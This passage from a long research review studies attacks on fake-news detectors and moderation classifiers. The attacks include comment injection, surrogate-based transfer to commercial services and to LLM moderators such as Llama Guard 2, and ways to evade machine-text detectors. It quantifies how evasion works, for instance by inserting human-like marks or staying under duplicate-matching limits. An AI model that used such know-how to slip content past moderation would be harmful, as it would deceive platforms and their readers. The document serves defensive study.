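and moving probability from any comment to one with a lower loss always reduces this sum. The minimum is to write only the best comment. Different articles may have different best comments, which leaves some variety, but a comment that works almost everywhere can take over.

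Training against a discriminator has a similar effect. *Meta-CoTGAN* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how text GANs that begin with ordinary likelihood training concentrate on part of the data once adversarial training starts. To counter this, the paper trains a language model alongside the generator and penalises the generator when it gives real sentences much less probability than the language model does.

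Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) found in *Language GANs Falling Short* that most official implementations of language GANs were so prone to extreme mode collapse that published results were hard to reproduce. Anyone who retrains Malcom could easily run into the same problem.

#### The temperature setting

After training, an attacker can still choose between safer and more varied text by changing the temperature. If the generator gives word *i* a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, then at temperature *α* it chooses that word with probability

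*p*<sub>i</sub><sup>1/α</sup> / ∑<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub><sup>1/α</sup>.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the generator has written "Has anyone" and has three candidates for the next word.

| Temperature | "confirmed" | "seen" | "read" | Chance that two comments use the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
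| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effect compounds over a whole comment. If a comment consists of ten such choices, about one pair of comments in 16,000 is identical at temperature 1, and about one in 1,024 at 0.5. Among 1,000 comments, that makes about 31 identical pairs at temperature 1 and about 490 at 0.5.

Caccia and colleagues show the trade-off between fluency and diversity in a generator trained on news. At temperature 2, its sentences were ungrammatical. At 1, they were grammatical but often incoherent. At 0.7, they were good and still varied enough, and at 0, it wrote the same sentence every time.

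Caccia and colleagues also tested a measure that scores only quality, where lower is better. LeakGAN, one of the stronger text GANs of the time, had scored 7.04. A plain likelihood generator scored 9.40 at temperature 1, but 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, where its output hardly varies. When they compared quality and diversity together across a range of temperatures, the plain generators beat the GANs throughout.

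Malcom's style module raised the plain generator's BLEU from 0.645 to 0.741, but lowering the temperature might have done the same without a discriminator. Le and colleagues didn't test this. They present the ability to trade quality against diversity as an advantage over retrieval, but don't report how Malcom's scores change with temperature.

Nie and colleagues vary a different setting, the Gumbel-softmax temperature used in training, which works in the opposite direction. In their tests on image captions, lowering the final temperature from 0.01 to 0.001 improved NLL-gen from 0.756 to 0.655 and reduced BLEU for word pairs from 0.849 to 0.814.

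### Is retrieved text more varied than generated text?

Le and colleagues don't establish whether real comments are more diverse than generated ones. They report no NLL-gen score for CopyCat or for the three editing attacks that start from its comments, because NLL-gen requires a generator's probabilities and CopyCat has no generator. They say that real comments use a more diverse vocabulary, but they infer this from the low BLEU score and don't measure it.

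Self-BLEU would have worked for all the attacks, as would reverse perplexity, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes. To measure reverse perplexity, a researcher would train one language model on CopyCat's comments and another on Malcom's, then see which better predicts new human comments.

Montahaei and colleagues scored human and generated short photo captions with the same measures. The table shows their results for sequences of up to four words. RankGAN is a text GAN whose discriminator ranks sentences by how real they look. MS-Jaccard compares how often each word sequence occurs in the captions being scored and in a separate set of human captions, so badly written or repetitive captions score lower.

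| Captions by | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | MS-Jaccard (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.622 | 0.489 | 0.430 |
| Plain likelihood generator | 0.507 | 0.425 | 0.322 |
| RankGAN | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.224 |

Measured by self-BLEU, the plain generator's text was more varied than human text, and RankGAN's was less varied. Some of the plain generator's variety was probably odd wording, since its BLEU score was the lowest of the three. Human text scored best on the combined measure. *Texygen*, which used captions from the same collection, reports that every generator it tested was less varied than the human text, including with plain likelihood training. This matches the result for RankGAN but conflicts with the one for the plain generator.

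Even a clear result for human text wouldn't establish how diverse retrieval attacks are, because a retrieval attacker doesn't post a random sample of human comments. In the earlier example, the attacker draws 3,000 posts from 200 strong candidates, so the posts contain at most 200 different texts. A generator could write 3,000 different texts or repeat one 3,000 times. A fair test would compute self-BLEU on equal numbers of comments as each attacker would post them, including repeats.

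### Could readers recognise Malcom's comments?

Le and colleagues recruited more than 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them comments on 187 PHEME articles. The p-value in the table is the probability of doing at least this well by guessing.

| Task | Responses | Correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a Malcom comment as machine-written | 46 | 60.9% | 0.068 |
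| Recognise a human comment as human | 56 | 58.2% | 0.111 |
| Pick the machine-written comment from a pair | 120 | 54.2% | 0.181 |

None of the results was statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and Le and colleagues conclude that Malcom's comments are very hard to tell from human ones. But a non-significant result means only that guessing could plausibly have produced it. For the first task, the data are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47%, which is no better than guessing, to 75%.

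The test was also too small to reliably detect a modest ability. If readers could recognise 60% of Malcom's comments, a test with 46 responses would miss this about six times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 150 responses. The first result was so close to the significance threshold that one more correct answer would have lowered its p-value to 0.035.

Across the first two tasks combined, readers gave about 60 correct answers out of roughly 100. Guessing would do at least that well less than 5% of the time. This suggests that readers did slightly better than chance, but the evidence is weak because the tasks were combined after the fact and one person may have given several of the answers.

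### Readers and newer models

In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people judged whether each of 2,212 tweets was written by a human or an ordinary language model, and were right 61.2% of the time. That is almost the same accuracy as in Malcom's first test, but with this many judgements, luck is not a plausible explanation.

The researchers then used a model they had fine-tuned to write more human-like posts, and readers' accuracy on 2,156 tweets fell to 53.9%. Answering "human" every time would have scored almost the same, since people wrote 53.6% of the tweets.

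Go and colleagues let their raters answer that they were uncertain. The raters thought a person had written 67.1% of the machine-written comments and 72.9% of the human ones. They thought a machine had written 19.3% of the machine-written comments and 10.5% of the human ones. However, Go and colleagues had designed their prompts carefully, and found that simpler ones often produced repetitive or easily recognised comments.

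*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) informally examined random samples of simulated Reddit comments and found them hard to tell from real ones by eye. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) ran a formal test with 1,054 participants and six models. Readers couldn't reliably distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, even when the model had only seven billion parameters. This result is also non-significant, but it comes from 2,318 judgements, ten times as many as in Malcom's test, so it is stronger evidence that readers lack a useful ability to tell the difference. However, the test used news articles, which have a more uniform style than comments.

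Readers can spot generated text much better when nobody has tried to disguise it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for survey answers that paid participants had got from a language model. The study's automatic checks had also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected. The researchers attribute the raters' success mainly to a lack of evasive tactics. Unlike an attacker, someone who wants to finish a survey quickly has little reason to make a model's answer sound human.

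### How alike are the outputs of current models?

Most of these tests show readers one text at a time. A comment that passes alone may stand out beside nine others from the same model.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

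These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request are bound to be more alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained, but Schaeffer and colleagues noted that nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

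*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison a month later. For the same prompts, answers from a single model had an average similarity of 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from people 0.657. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language tested. Part of the gap may reflect layout and tone, since people differ in how they spell, punctuate and format a reply as well as in what they think. Still, of all the comparisons between human and generated text, this is the most relevant to current models.

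An attacker can recover some of the variety by using several models, as Tong and colleagues did with three and Go and colleagues did with fourteen, although 0.750 is still well above the human figure. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. An attacker who posts one comment under each of many articles changes the prompt every time, because the prompt includes the article. The similarity is a greater risk for an attacker who needs ten comments under the same article.

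Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They had a language model label what each of 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. To summarise such a list, they calculated an effective number of ideas,

exp(−∑<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub> log *s*<sub>i</sub>),

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of idea *i*. Three equally common ideas give 3. If one idea accounts for nearly everything, the result is close to 1. Among the answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, despite the hundreds of different wordings.

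### Many texts and one argument: the 2017 net neutrality comments

A large campaign can vary the wording of its comments while repeating the same argument. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular sites. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments in favour of repeal that seemed to come from a single template. A program had apparently filled the positions in a fixed argument with interchangeable phrases, a method that needed no language model.

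Such a set is difficult to measure. Suppose a template for a comment asking the council to open the library on Sundays has ten positions, with four interchangeable words for each. That allows 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, different comments. If a program fills in the template at random 10,000 times, only about 48 pairs will be identical, so a search for exact duplicates would find almost nothing.

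Self-BLEU can make comments from the template look varied or repetitive, depending on how many are compared. Two comments look quite varied, because on average they have the same word in only 2.5 of the ten positions, and the chance that they match across a given run of four positions is 1 in 256. In the full set of 10,000, each run of four words appears in about 39 other comments, so self-BLEU is close to 1. NLL-gen would be infinite, because the template assigns zero probability to any comment it can't produce.

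Counting distinct arguments measures diversity more directly. All 10,000 comments make the same request for the same reason, so the effective number of ideas is 1. Someone who read only one comment would have no reason to suspect the rest.

A current language model could write a new sentence for each comment instead of swapping synonyms, which would lower self-BLEU but wouldn't necessarily add arguments. If it returned to one reason for Sunday opening as often as the models in Schaeffer and colleagues' test returned to the river, about 8,000 of the 10,000 comments would still make the same point.

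## Transfer to classifiers, datasets and topics the attacker has not seen

Platforms rarely publish their classifiers, so an attacker usually has to develop an attack on a surrogate classifier and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Transfer is easiest when the two classifiers have the same design and training data and differ only in random seed. It is harder when the target has a different design, such as a convolutional network where the surrogate is recurrent, or was trained on different data, such as a platform's private removal records. An attack may also transfer poorly to a new topic or language, where the classifier may respond to different words.

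Tests of comment injection have concentrated on different random starts and designs. They give much less evidence about different training data, topics or languages.

### Why a text that fools one classifier can fool another

Classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn similar cues. If readers often ask for confirmation under fake articles but rarely under real ones, any detector trained on those articles can learn to treat such questions as a sign of a fake. But each detector also learns quirks that other detectors don't share, and an attacker who looks for the largest effect on a surrogate may exploit one of them.

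Suppose the surrogate and the target both score the library story 0.30, and both label an article fake at 0.50 or above. The comment "Has anyone confirmed this?" raises both scores to 0.52. "Best season so far" raises the surrogate's score to 0.65 because of a quirk in that model, but raises the target's only to 0.33. An attacker who sees only the surrogate's scores posts the second comment, which fails, although the first would have worked.

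A simple model gives an idea of how much effect an attacker can expect to lose. Suppose a comment's effect on each detector is the sum of a shared part and a quirk, and that these vary independently around zero with normal distributions. If the comment changes the surrogate's score by *e*, its expected effect on the target is

*e* · *σ*<sub>c</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + *σ*<sub>q</sub>²),

where *σ*<sub>c</sub>² is the variance of the shared part and *σ*<sub>q</sub>² that of the quirks. If the two are equal, half the effect transfers. An attacker who averages the scores of three surrogates with independent quirks divides *σ*<sub>q</sub>² by three, so three quarters of the effect transfers.

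Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer between 63 classifiers that sorted news by topic or film reviews by opinion. They replaced words with synonyms until one classifier was wrong, then gave the altered text to the others. Among classifiers built on LSTM, a type of recurrent network, 44.8% of the news texts that fooled one also fooled another. From LSTM to convolutional networks the rate was 35.3%, and from LSTM to BERT and its relatives it was 19.0%. (These rates can include texts that the second classifier would have got wrong anyway.)

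Transfer in the opposite direction, from the BERT family to LSTM, was 35.7%. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT models spread their attention over more words, which makes it harder to change their output by replacing a few. The other classifiers often relied on certain keywords.

Transfer fell most when the classifiers differed in how they split text into words, word pieces or characters. On the news texts, changing only this lowered the transfer rate by 28.6 points compared with a retrained copy of the same classifier. Changing the network's design lowered it by 19.7 points and changing its depth by 6.6. The order was the same for a second attack, which used a genetic algorithm to find replacements, but its largest drop on the news texts was only 3.0 points. How much an attacker's choice of surrogate matters can therefore depend on the editing method.

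Texts built to fool several classifiers at once transferred much better, as the simple model predicts. For some targets, they even transferred better than texts built on a retrained copy of the target. Yuan and colleagues derived general replacement rules from these texts, such as replacing "keep" with "preserve", and used them to produce some news texts that fooled all 63 classifiers. Since the classifiers differed so much in design, their shared training data probably explains the transfer.

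### Five unseen fake-news detectors

Le and colleagues developed their attacks on one recurrent network and then tested them on five other detectors. The attacker tried to make the detectors label articles as real, using articles that had no comments besides the attacker's. The table gives the average success rate over the five unseen detectors.

| Attack | GossipCop | Points above baseline | PHEME | Points above baseline |
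|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baseline" | 54.5% | 0 | 54.0% | 0 |
| CopyCat | 72.5% | 18.0 | 74.6% | 20.6 |
| TextBugger | 76.7% | 22.2 | 81.7% | 27.7 |
| Universal trigger | 77.0% | 22.5 | 77.2% | 23.2 |
| HotFlip | 82.0% | 27.5 | 81.9% | 27.9 |
| Malcom | 92.1% | 37.6 | 86.5% | 32.5 |
| Malcom without its style losses | 92.1% | 37.6 | 92.6% | 38.6 |

Malcom did best of the five attacks on both datasets. Its lead over HotFlip was about ten points on GossipCop and under five on PHEME. Malcom's gain over the baseline was about twice CopyCat's on GossipCop and 1.6 times CopyCat's on PHEME, though the exact meaning of the baseline is uncertain.

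The editing attacks also look fairly successful, but most of their success came from the retrieved comments they started with. The next table shows how many percentage points each edit added to CopyCat's success rate on the surrogate and on the unseen detectors.

| Edit | GossipCop, surrogate | GossipCop, unseen | PHEME, surrogate | PHEME, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 30.6 | 9.5 | 17.4 | 7.3 |
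| TextBugger | 25.2 | 4.2 | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Universal trigger | 43.2 | 4.5 | 16.7 | 2.6 |

The GossipCop comparison exaggerates how much of their effect the edits lose on unseen detectors, because CopyCat did unusually badly against the surrogate there, which left the edits more room to improve on it. On PHEME, CopyCat's rates were similar on the surrogate and the unseen detectors, but the edits still lost more than half of their effect.

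The universal trigger lost the most effectiveness against unseen detectors. One of these was a recurrent network of the same design as the surrogate. On PHEME, CopyCat's comments fooled it 78.3% of the time both with and without the trigger. The trigger had evidently exploited a quirk of the trained surrogate that the second network didn't share.

Malcom may transfer better because it writes the whole comment and can include several cues that detectors share, while the edits change or add only a few words. Le and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

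Malcom's success rate fell relatively little when the target detector had a different design. On GossipCop, it succeeded 96.3% of the time against the second recurrent network and 91.0% on average against the other four detectors. On PHEME, the figures were 89.3% and 85.8%. But the detectors are more alike than one would expect from their names, because four of the five encode the article with the same Universal Sentence Encoder. Malcom and CopyCat both had their lowest success rates against dEFEND on PHEME, at 76.0% and 64.4% respectively.

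### What fluency costs on unseen detectors

Malcom's realism and relevance losses make its comments read better, but on PHEME they lowered its average success on unseen detectors from 92.6% to 86.5%, a difference of about 12 of the roughly 198 fake articles in the test set. The drop was smaller on the surrogate detector, at 3.4 points.

The effect of the style losses on attack success also depended on the detector. On PHEME, they lowered success by 10.5 points against dEFEND and by about 7 against three of the others, while CSI was very slightly easier to fool with the fluent comments. On GossipCop, average success didn't change, because the style losses raised it against CSI from 87.5% to 91.1% but lowered it by one to two points against three other detectors.

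One possible explanation for the PHEME result is that the strongest shared cues were words that looked odd or irrelevant in a comment, so a generator trained to write naturally used fewer of them. This wouldn't explain why fluency didn't make the attack less effective overall on GossipCop. With two datasets and so few articles, it's hard to say whether fluency usually makes attacks less effective.

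### Retrieved comments also transfer

Koren and colleagues chose existing comments by measuring each one's influence on a surrogate classifier, which was RoBERTa, TextCNN or a recurrent network. They then posted them under articles judged by dEFEND, TextCNN or RoBERTa. In nearly all cases, this attack was about as successful as CopyCat and Malcom, or more so.

This is further evidence that attacks can transfer without newly written text. But the 2024 abstract doesn't show how much less effective the comments were than those chosen using the target itself. RoBERTa and TextCNN each served as both surrogate and target, so some tests may have involved two detectors of the same design.

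As with CopyCat, the target may have trained on the same comment the attacker posts. The comment could then work against detectors of any design, because they would all have trained on it.

An attacker could similarly find words that influence one detector and use them in comments aimed at another, but Ahmed and Spezzano's abstract reports no separate test of this.

### The attacker and the target shared their training data

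Le and colleagues assume shared training data as a simplification, and expect a large overlap in practice rather than identical data. Koren and colleagues also gave the attacker the datasets, and Yuan and colleagues trained all their classifiers for each task on the same standard training set. The high transfer rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows the target's training data, and are probably too high for one who doesn't.

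Le and colleagues also did not test transfer across datasets. They never trained Malcom against a GossipCop detector and used it on a PHEME detector, or the reverse. A less demanding test would be to split GossipCop's roughly 4,300 training articles in half and train the surrogate on one half and the target on the other. Both would still learn from the same kind of celebrity news, so a drop in the attack's success would show how much it depends on the surrogate and target sharing training articles.

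*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), a study of image moderation, describes earlier findings that transfer can fall substantially when the surrogate and target differ in the source of their data, their design or their class balance (the share of training examples with each label). Class balance would be hard for an attacker on the film forum to match. Only 400 of the forum's 200,000 archived comments, or 0.2%, give away an ending. A surrogate trained on equal numbers of spoilers and harmless comments might flag comments on much weaker evidence than the forum's classifier does.

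### New topics and languages

None of the comment-injection tests withheld a whole topic from the attacker, such as one of the nine events in PHEME. The attack methods would probably differ in how well they worked on a new topic. A retrieval attacker could still use generic comments, but the universal trigger would need new topic words. Malcom could write a comment on the new topic, but only with words it had learned from the old ones. It couldn't write in another language without new training.

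A prompted language model avoids much of this problem. The method that Tong and colleagues used worked on both Chinese and English datasets, and it had no surrogate to overfit. Only the method of writing comments carried over between languages. An individual comment would need translating, and a detector trained in the other language might respond to it differently.

### Transfer to commercial moderation services

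*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, notes that researchers have paid little attention to services other than Perspective and OpenAI's. The main transfer tests use the same two.

Shen and colleagues ran their surrogate attack with TextFooler on Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate. For each target, they trained a BERT surrogate and a RoBERTa surrogate on the target's output for about 5,800 texts. They didn't know what data Perspective and OpenAI's service had been trained on, which makes this test more realistic than one with shared training data. But the surrogates learned directly from the target's scores, which Le and colleagues' attacker couldn't obtain.

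| Target | Surrogate | Agreement with target on ordinary texts | Edits that fooled the surrogate | Edits that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | RoBERTa | 95.5% | 99.2% | 47.1% |
| Perspective | BERT | 95.0% | 100% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | RoBERTa | 93.6% | 95.6% | 32.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | BERT | 93.3% | 100% | 25.4% |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 95.5% | 96.6% | 49.6% |
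| TweetHate | BERT | 93.3% | 98.3% | 20.8% |

A surrogate's agreement with the target on ordinary texts is a poor predictor of how well attacks transfer. The two surrogates for Perspective matched its labels almost equally often, but edits built on RoBERTa evaded it about nine percentage points more often than those built on BERT. The editor also stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes, so many texts probably end up just below the surrogate's threshold. A small difference between the surrogate and the target is then enough for the target to flag them.

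Using the surrogate's gradients to choose the edits raised the success rate on the targets by only 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. The amount of training data made more difference. With a RoBERTa surrogate trained on 100 texts, the success rate against TweetHate was 23.3%, less than half the rate with the full training set.

Attacking through a surrogate also produced worse text. Against Perspective, TextFooler changed 18.9% of the words when it used the RoBERTa surrogate and 11.9% when it queried Perspective directly. Average perplexity was 179 with the surrogate and 109 without it. Many of the directly edited texts were no longer hateful, and the transferred texts may have kept their meaning even less often, so 47.1% is probably too high an estimate of successful filter evasion.

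A surrogate saves the attacker queries because its training texts need to be labelled only once. Labelling 5,800 texts takes about as many queries as editing 18 texts directly against Perspective, at 329 queries each. After that, the attacker needs to submit each new text only once. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) limited their requests to Perspective to 60 a minute in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. At that rate, the labelling would take just over an hour and a half.

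Becker and colleagues repeated both the direct and the surrogate attacks. They replaced the now-deprecated OpenAI model that Shen and colleagues had tested with its successor, omni-moderation. They trained surrogates on either the original texts or a new collection written by nine language models. Their results confirmed the overall findings, although they concluded that the original success rates were slightly too high. The newer OpenAI model was slightly more robust.

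Part of the overestimate probably came from the choice of texts. Shen and colleagues used a lower threshold to select texts that counted as caught by OpenAI's service than to judge whether an attack had worked. As a result, 6 of the 120 texts already counted as harmless before any editing. When Becker and colleagues drew another 120 texts using consistent thresholds, the success rate of direct attacks on OpenAI's service and TweetHate was 6.2 percentage points lower on average. With so few texts, some of that difference could be chance. The drop is still large enough to cast doubt on small differences between surrogates, but not on the gap of almost 29 points for TweetHate.

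### Transfer to language models used as moderators

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested whether edits that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa would also fool Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta that labels text safe or unsafe. The edits changed 1.8% to 3.1% of its correct verdicts on Jigsaw and 8.3% to 14.6% on ToxiGen. A direct attack that used Llama Guard 2's own parameters succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, so the model was vulnerable mostly to edits made specifically for it.

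Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the transfer negligible, but their averages include harmless texts, and an attacker only needs to get toxic texts past the filter. Llama Guard 2 missed 42.2% of the toxic ToxiGen texts it had previously recognised after edits built on BERT, and 30.8% after edits built on RoBERTa. These rates are in the same range as those for the commercial services. However, some of the edited texts may no longer have been toxic, and a comparison with random word changes would help show how much of the effect came from the attack.

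The overall rate on Jigsaw is low for a different reason. Llama Guard 2's safety categories don't cover ordinary rudeness, and it recognised only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments when they were unedited. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the target enforces different rules, in which case the rate doesn't measure how well the target would resist an attack on the rules it does enforce.

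The rules are an even bigger unknown with a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a platform's written policy as part of its input. An attacker can download the same model and use it as a surrogate with the target's exact design and parameters. But platforms can give the model different policies, and a comment that passes under one may fail under another. The attacker has to guess the policy unless the platform publishes its full text.

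## Which defences stop which attacks

No defence that researchers have tested stops retrieval, editing and generation attacks alike. Spelling filters mainly catch edited comments, duplicate matching catches copied ones, and detectors of machine-written text catch generated ones. All three also catch comments by ordinary users, and on a large platform even a small error rate affects many people. A platform can instead retrain or alter the classifier, which leaves every comment in place but may protect only against attacks like those used in training.

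A platform can defend against comment injection by withholding suspicious comments from the fake-news detector while leaving them on the page. People can still read a wrongly flagged user's comment, but it no longer influences the detector's verdict on the article. This milder alternative to deletion isn't available against filter evasion, because there the platform has to judge the comment itself.

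### Spelling and relevance filters

Le and colleagues tested a filter that combined their spelling check with a relevance check. The spelling check drops any comment with more than one suspicious word. The relevance check uses a topic model and drops any comment that scores more than 0.05 below the article's title.

The filter cut the success of HotFlip and TextBugger by around two thirds, while Malcom remained the most successful attack on both datasets. TextBugger is easy to catch because it puts a space inside "gave", and the two resulting fragments, "ga" and "ve", are enough for removal. HotFlip's "got" is an ordinary word, so much of HotFlip's loss probably comes from the retrieved comments it edits. The spelling check alone removed about a third of those before any editing. The universal trigger uses ordinary words typical of the article's topic, so it adds no misspellings and may help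 a comment pass the relevance check.

Without its style losses, Malcom's success rate fell from nearly 100% to a figure printed in the paper as "0.64%". This probably means 64%, since the paper's tables give rates as fractions.

The spelling check removed a smaller share of Malcom's comments than of real comments by the people whose writing Malcom had learned from. It is also more likely to remove long comments than short ones, because it removes any comment with at least two suspicious words. If one word in ten looks suspicious to the recogniser, perhaps because it is slang, a name or a typing error, the chance of removal is 8% for a 5-word comment, 34% for a 12-word comment and 61% for a 20-word comment. The 12-word figure is close to the third that the filter removed. A limit on the share of suspicious words would treat long comments more fairly, but it would also let an attacker make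 more edits in them.

The relevance check probably affects different people. Under the story about the library's Sunday opening, a reader might answer another commenter with "Yes, she taught my brother too". The reply makes sense in the conversation but contains no words related to the article's topic.

### Matching duplicates

Software can catch exact copies with little computation by storing a fingerprint of every comment and checking each new one against them. The check has to cover the whole site because a retrieved comment was usually first posted under a different article. To catch lightly edited copies too, the software has to measure how many characters differ, as Richard and colleagues did with their 31% limit for tweets. It would still miss a thorough paraphrase, and it would miss generated comments unless the generator repeated itself.

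The evidence on how strictly platforms match duplicates is indirect. Just over half of the 1,134 YouTube bots that Na and colleagues found reusing comments were still active six months later, so YouTube either didn't match those comments or didn't act on the matches.

Platforms have good reason to be cautious, since people often write nearly the same thing. "Great news for the town" and "great news for the team" differ in three of 23 characters, or 13%, so they would count as copies under the 31% limit, even if one comment is about a library and the other about football. So would "I think this is true" and "I think this isn't true".

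A platform could wait to act until a comment has appeared, say, ten times. This would catch the attacker in the earlier example, who posts 3,000 comments from a list of 200 and so uses each about 15 times. If the same attacker targeted 100 articles instead of 1,000, they would use each comment only once or twice and stay below the limit.

For comment injection, a more precise defence would compare new comments with the detector's own training data and ignore any matches when scoring the article. CopyCat takes all its comments from that data. If a user happened to repeat an old comment, it would stay on the page but not affect the verdict. An attacker could avoid the check by collecting comments elsewhere, though these would probably work less well.

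### Detecting machine-written comments

Le and colleagues trained a classifier on 91 psychological and linguistic features of the wording to tell Malcom's comments from the real ones that CopyCat had selected. It was right 68% of the time, and from this they estimate that it would remove about 70% of Malcom's comments and 30% of the real ones. The accuracy figure doesn't establish that split, because removing 90% of Malcom's comments and 54% of the real ones would also give 68% if the test contained equal numbers of each.

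Suppose an article has five real comments and five malicious ones, an attack ratio of 100%. On average, the filter leaves 3.5 real comments and 1.5 malicious ones. In general, if it removes a share *d* of the malicious comments and a share *e* of the real ones, a ratio *r* becomes

*r* (1 − *d*) / (1 − *e*).

The ratio here is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Malcom kept a success rate of at least 80% at a ratio of only 40%. So the filter would remove three in ten real comments, and the attack would still work about four times in five. Removing real comments helps the attacker, because the ratio would otherwise fall to 30%. The attacker can also restore the original ratio by posting 12 comments instead of 5.

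The filter would catch 70% of attackers who post only one comment. But if an attacker posts five and the filter's decisions are independent, at least one comment gets through 83% of the time.

#### Why one study reports 68% and another 99%

Koren and colleagues' 2024 abstract doesn't describe the detector or the test behind its 99% figure for synthetic comments. The project's earlier abstract, *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, also says that software can recognise Malcom's comments but gives no figure.

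A stronger detector could explain much of the gap. Go and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on the same Korean news comments. The best method based on word probabilities had an F1 score of 77.2%, while a language model trained on labelled examples reached 95.3%. Le and colleagues' classifier used only 91 features and was fairly weak by comparison.

The comments may also have been easier to recognise. If Koren and colleagues' version of Malcom produced repetitive text, as a poorly trained one does, almost any classifier could detect its comments. Accuracy also depends on the share of synthetic comments in the test. If only 1% were synthetic, calling every comment human would be 99% accurate.

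### What did XDAC find on Naver?

XDAC, Go and colleagues' detector, uses the untidiness of human writing to distinguish it from machine-written text. In their data, about 52% of human comments contained repeated characters, often for laughter or emphasis, compared with 12% of machine-written ones. Line breaks appeared in 10.2% of human comments and 0.001% of machine-written ones. Ordinary language models lose much of this information when they split text into word pieces. XDAC records each repetition and its length, and keeps spaces, line breaks and typical phrases. These changes raised the F1 score from 95.3% to 98.5%.

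The researchers then ran XDAC on 5.24 million comments posted between January 2023 and August 2024 on Naver, South Korea's leading news platform, and reported 27,029 of them as likely machine-written. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce 26,200 flags even if people had written every comment.

In testing, XDAC wrongly flagged 2.6% of human comments. At that rate, it would have flagged about 136,000 comments on Naver even if people had written all of them. It initially flagged 108,132, so its false-positive rate on Naver must have been somewhat lower than in testing. The total gives no evidence that a language model wrote any of the flagged comments.

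The 27,029 are the highest-scoring quarter of the 108,132, so the figure depends on where the researchers set the cutoff. The top tenth would have been about 10,800. Human comments are probably rarer among the highest scores, but Go and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate at the stricter cutoff.

The flagged comments also had the same language patterns as known machine-written ones, but this is weak evidence that they were machine-written, because XDAC looks for those patterns. The finding that some accounts had many flagged comments is more useful, although a person with a formal writing style could also be flagged repeatedly. A better check would be to run XDAC on Naver comments from before ChatGPT's release and see whether the share flagged rose afterwards.

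#### A better F1 score can mean more false accusations

The table uses test results for three detectors to calculate what each would flag if 1% of the 5.24 million comments, or 52,400, were machine-written. The plain language model does not have XDAC's changes, and GPT-4o is an OpenAI model that the researchers trained for the same task.

| Detector | F1 in testing | Machine-written comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
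|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 95.3% | 48,300 | 62,300 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 51,700 | 119,300 | 30% |
| XDAC | 98.5% | 52,000 | 134,900 | 28% |

XDAC has the best F1 score, but machine-written comments are far rarer on this imagined site than in the test data. Here, XDAC would catch about 3,800 more of them than the plain model and wrongly flag more than twice as many human comments. If a platform deleted everything XDAC flagged, nearly three quarters of the deleted comments would be by people. Using the flags to choose accounts for human review would be safer.

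A detector like Le and colleagues' probably poses the greatest risk to people who write carefully, without repeated letters or stray spaces. A spelling filter mostly removes comments by careless writers, so a platform that used both would remove comments from both groups. If the spelling filter removed a third of real comments and the detector removed 30% of the rest, the platform would lose more than half of all real comments.

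XDAC's advantage over GPT-4o is speed. XDAC checked the Naver comments in three and a half hours, while GPT-4o would need about 300 days at its reported rate of 0.2 comments a second.

An attacker who knows which features XDAC uses can imitate them. When Go and colleagues added up to 20 repeated characters to machine-written comments, XDAC's accuracy stayed above 96%, while the plain model's fell to 84.7%. Scattering typically human marks through the text was more effective. With 20% insertion, the plain model's accuracy fell to 7.9%. XDAC's accuracy also fell but remained higher than the plain model's.

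### Commercial detectors on short passages

Short comments contain little evidence for a detector to use. XDAC's F1 score was 99.1% for comments of more than 12 words and 94.1% for those with fewer than six.

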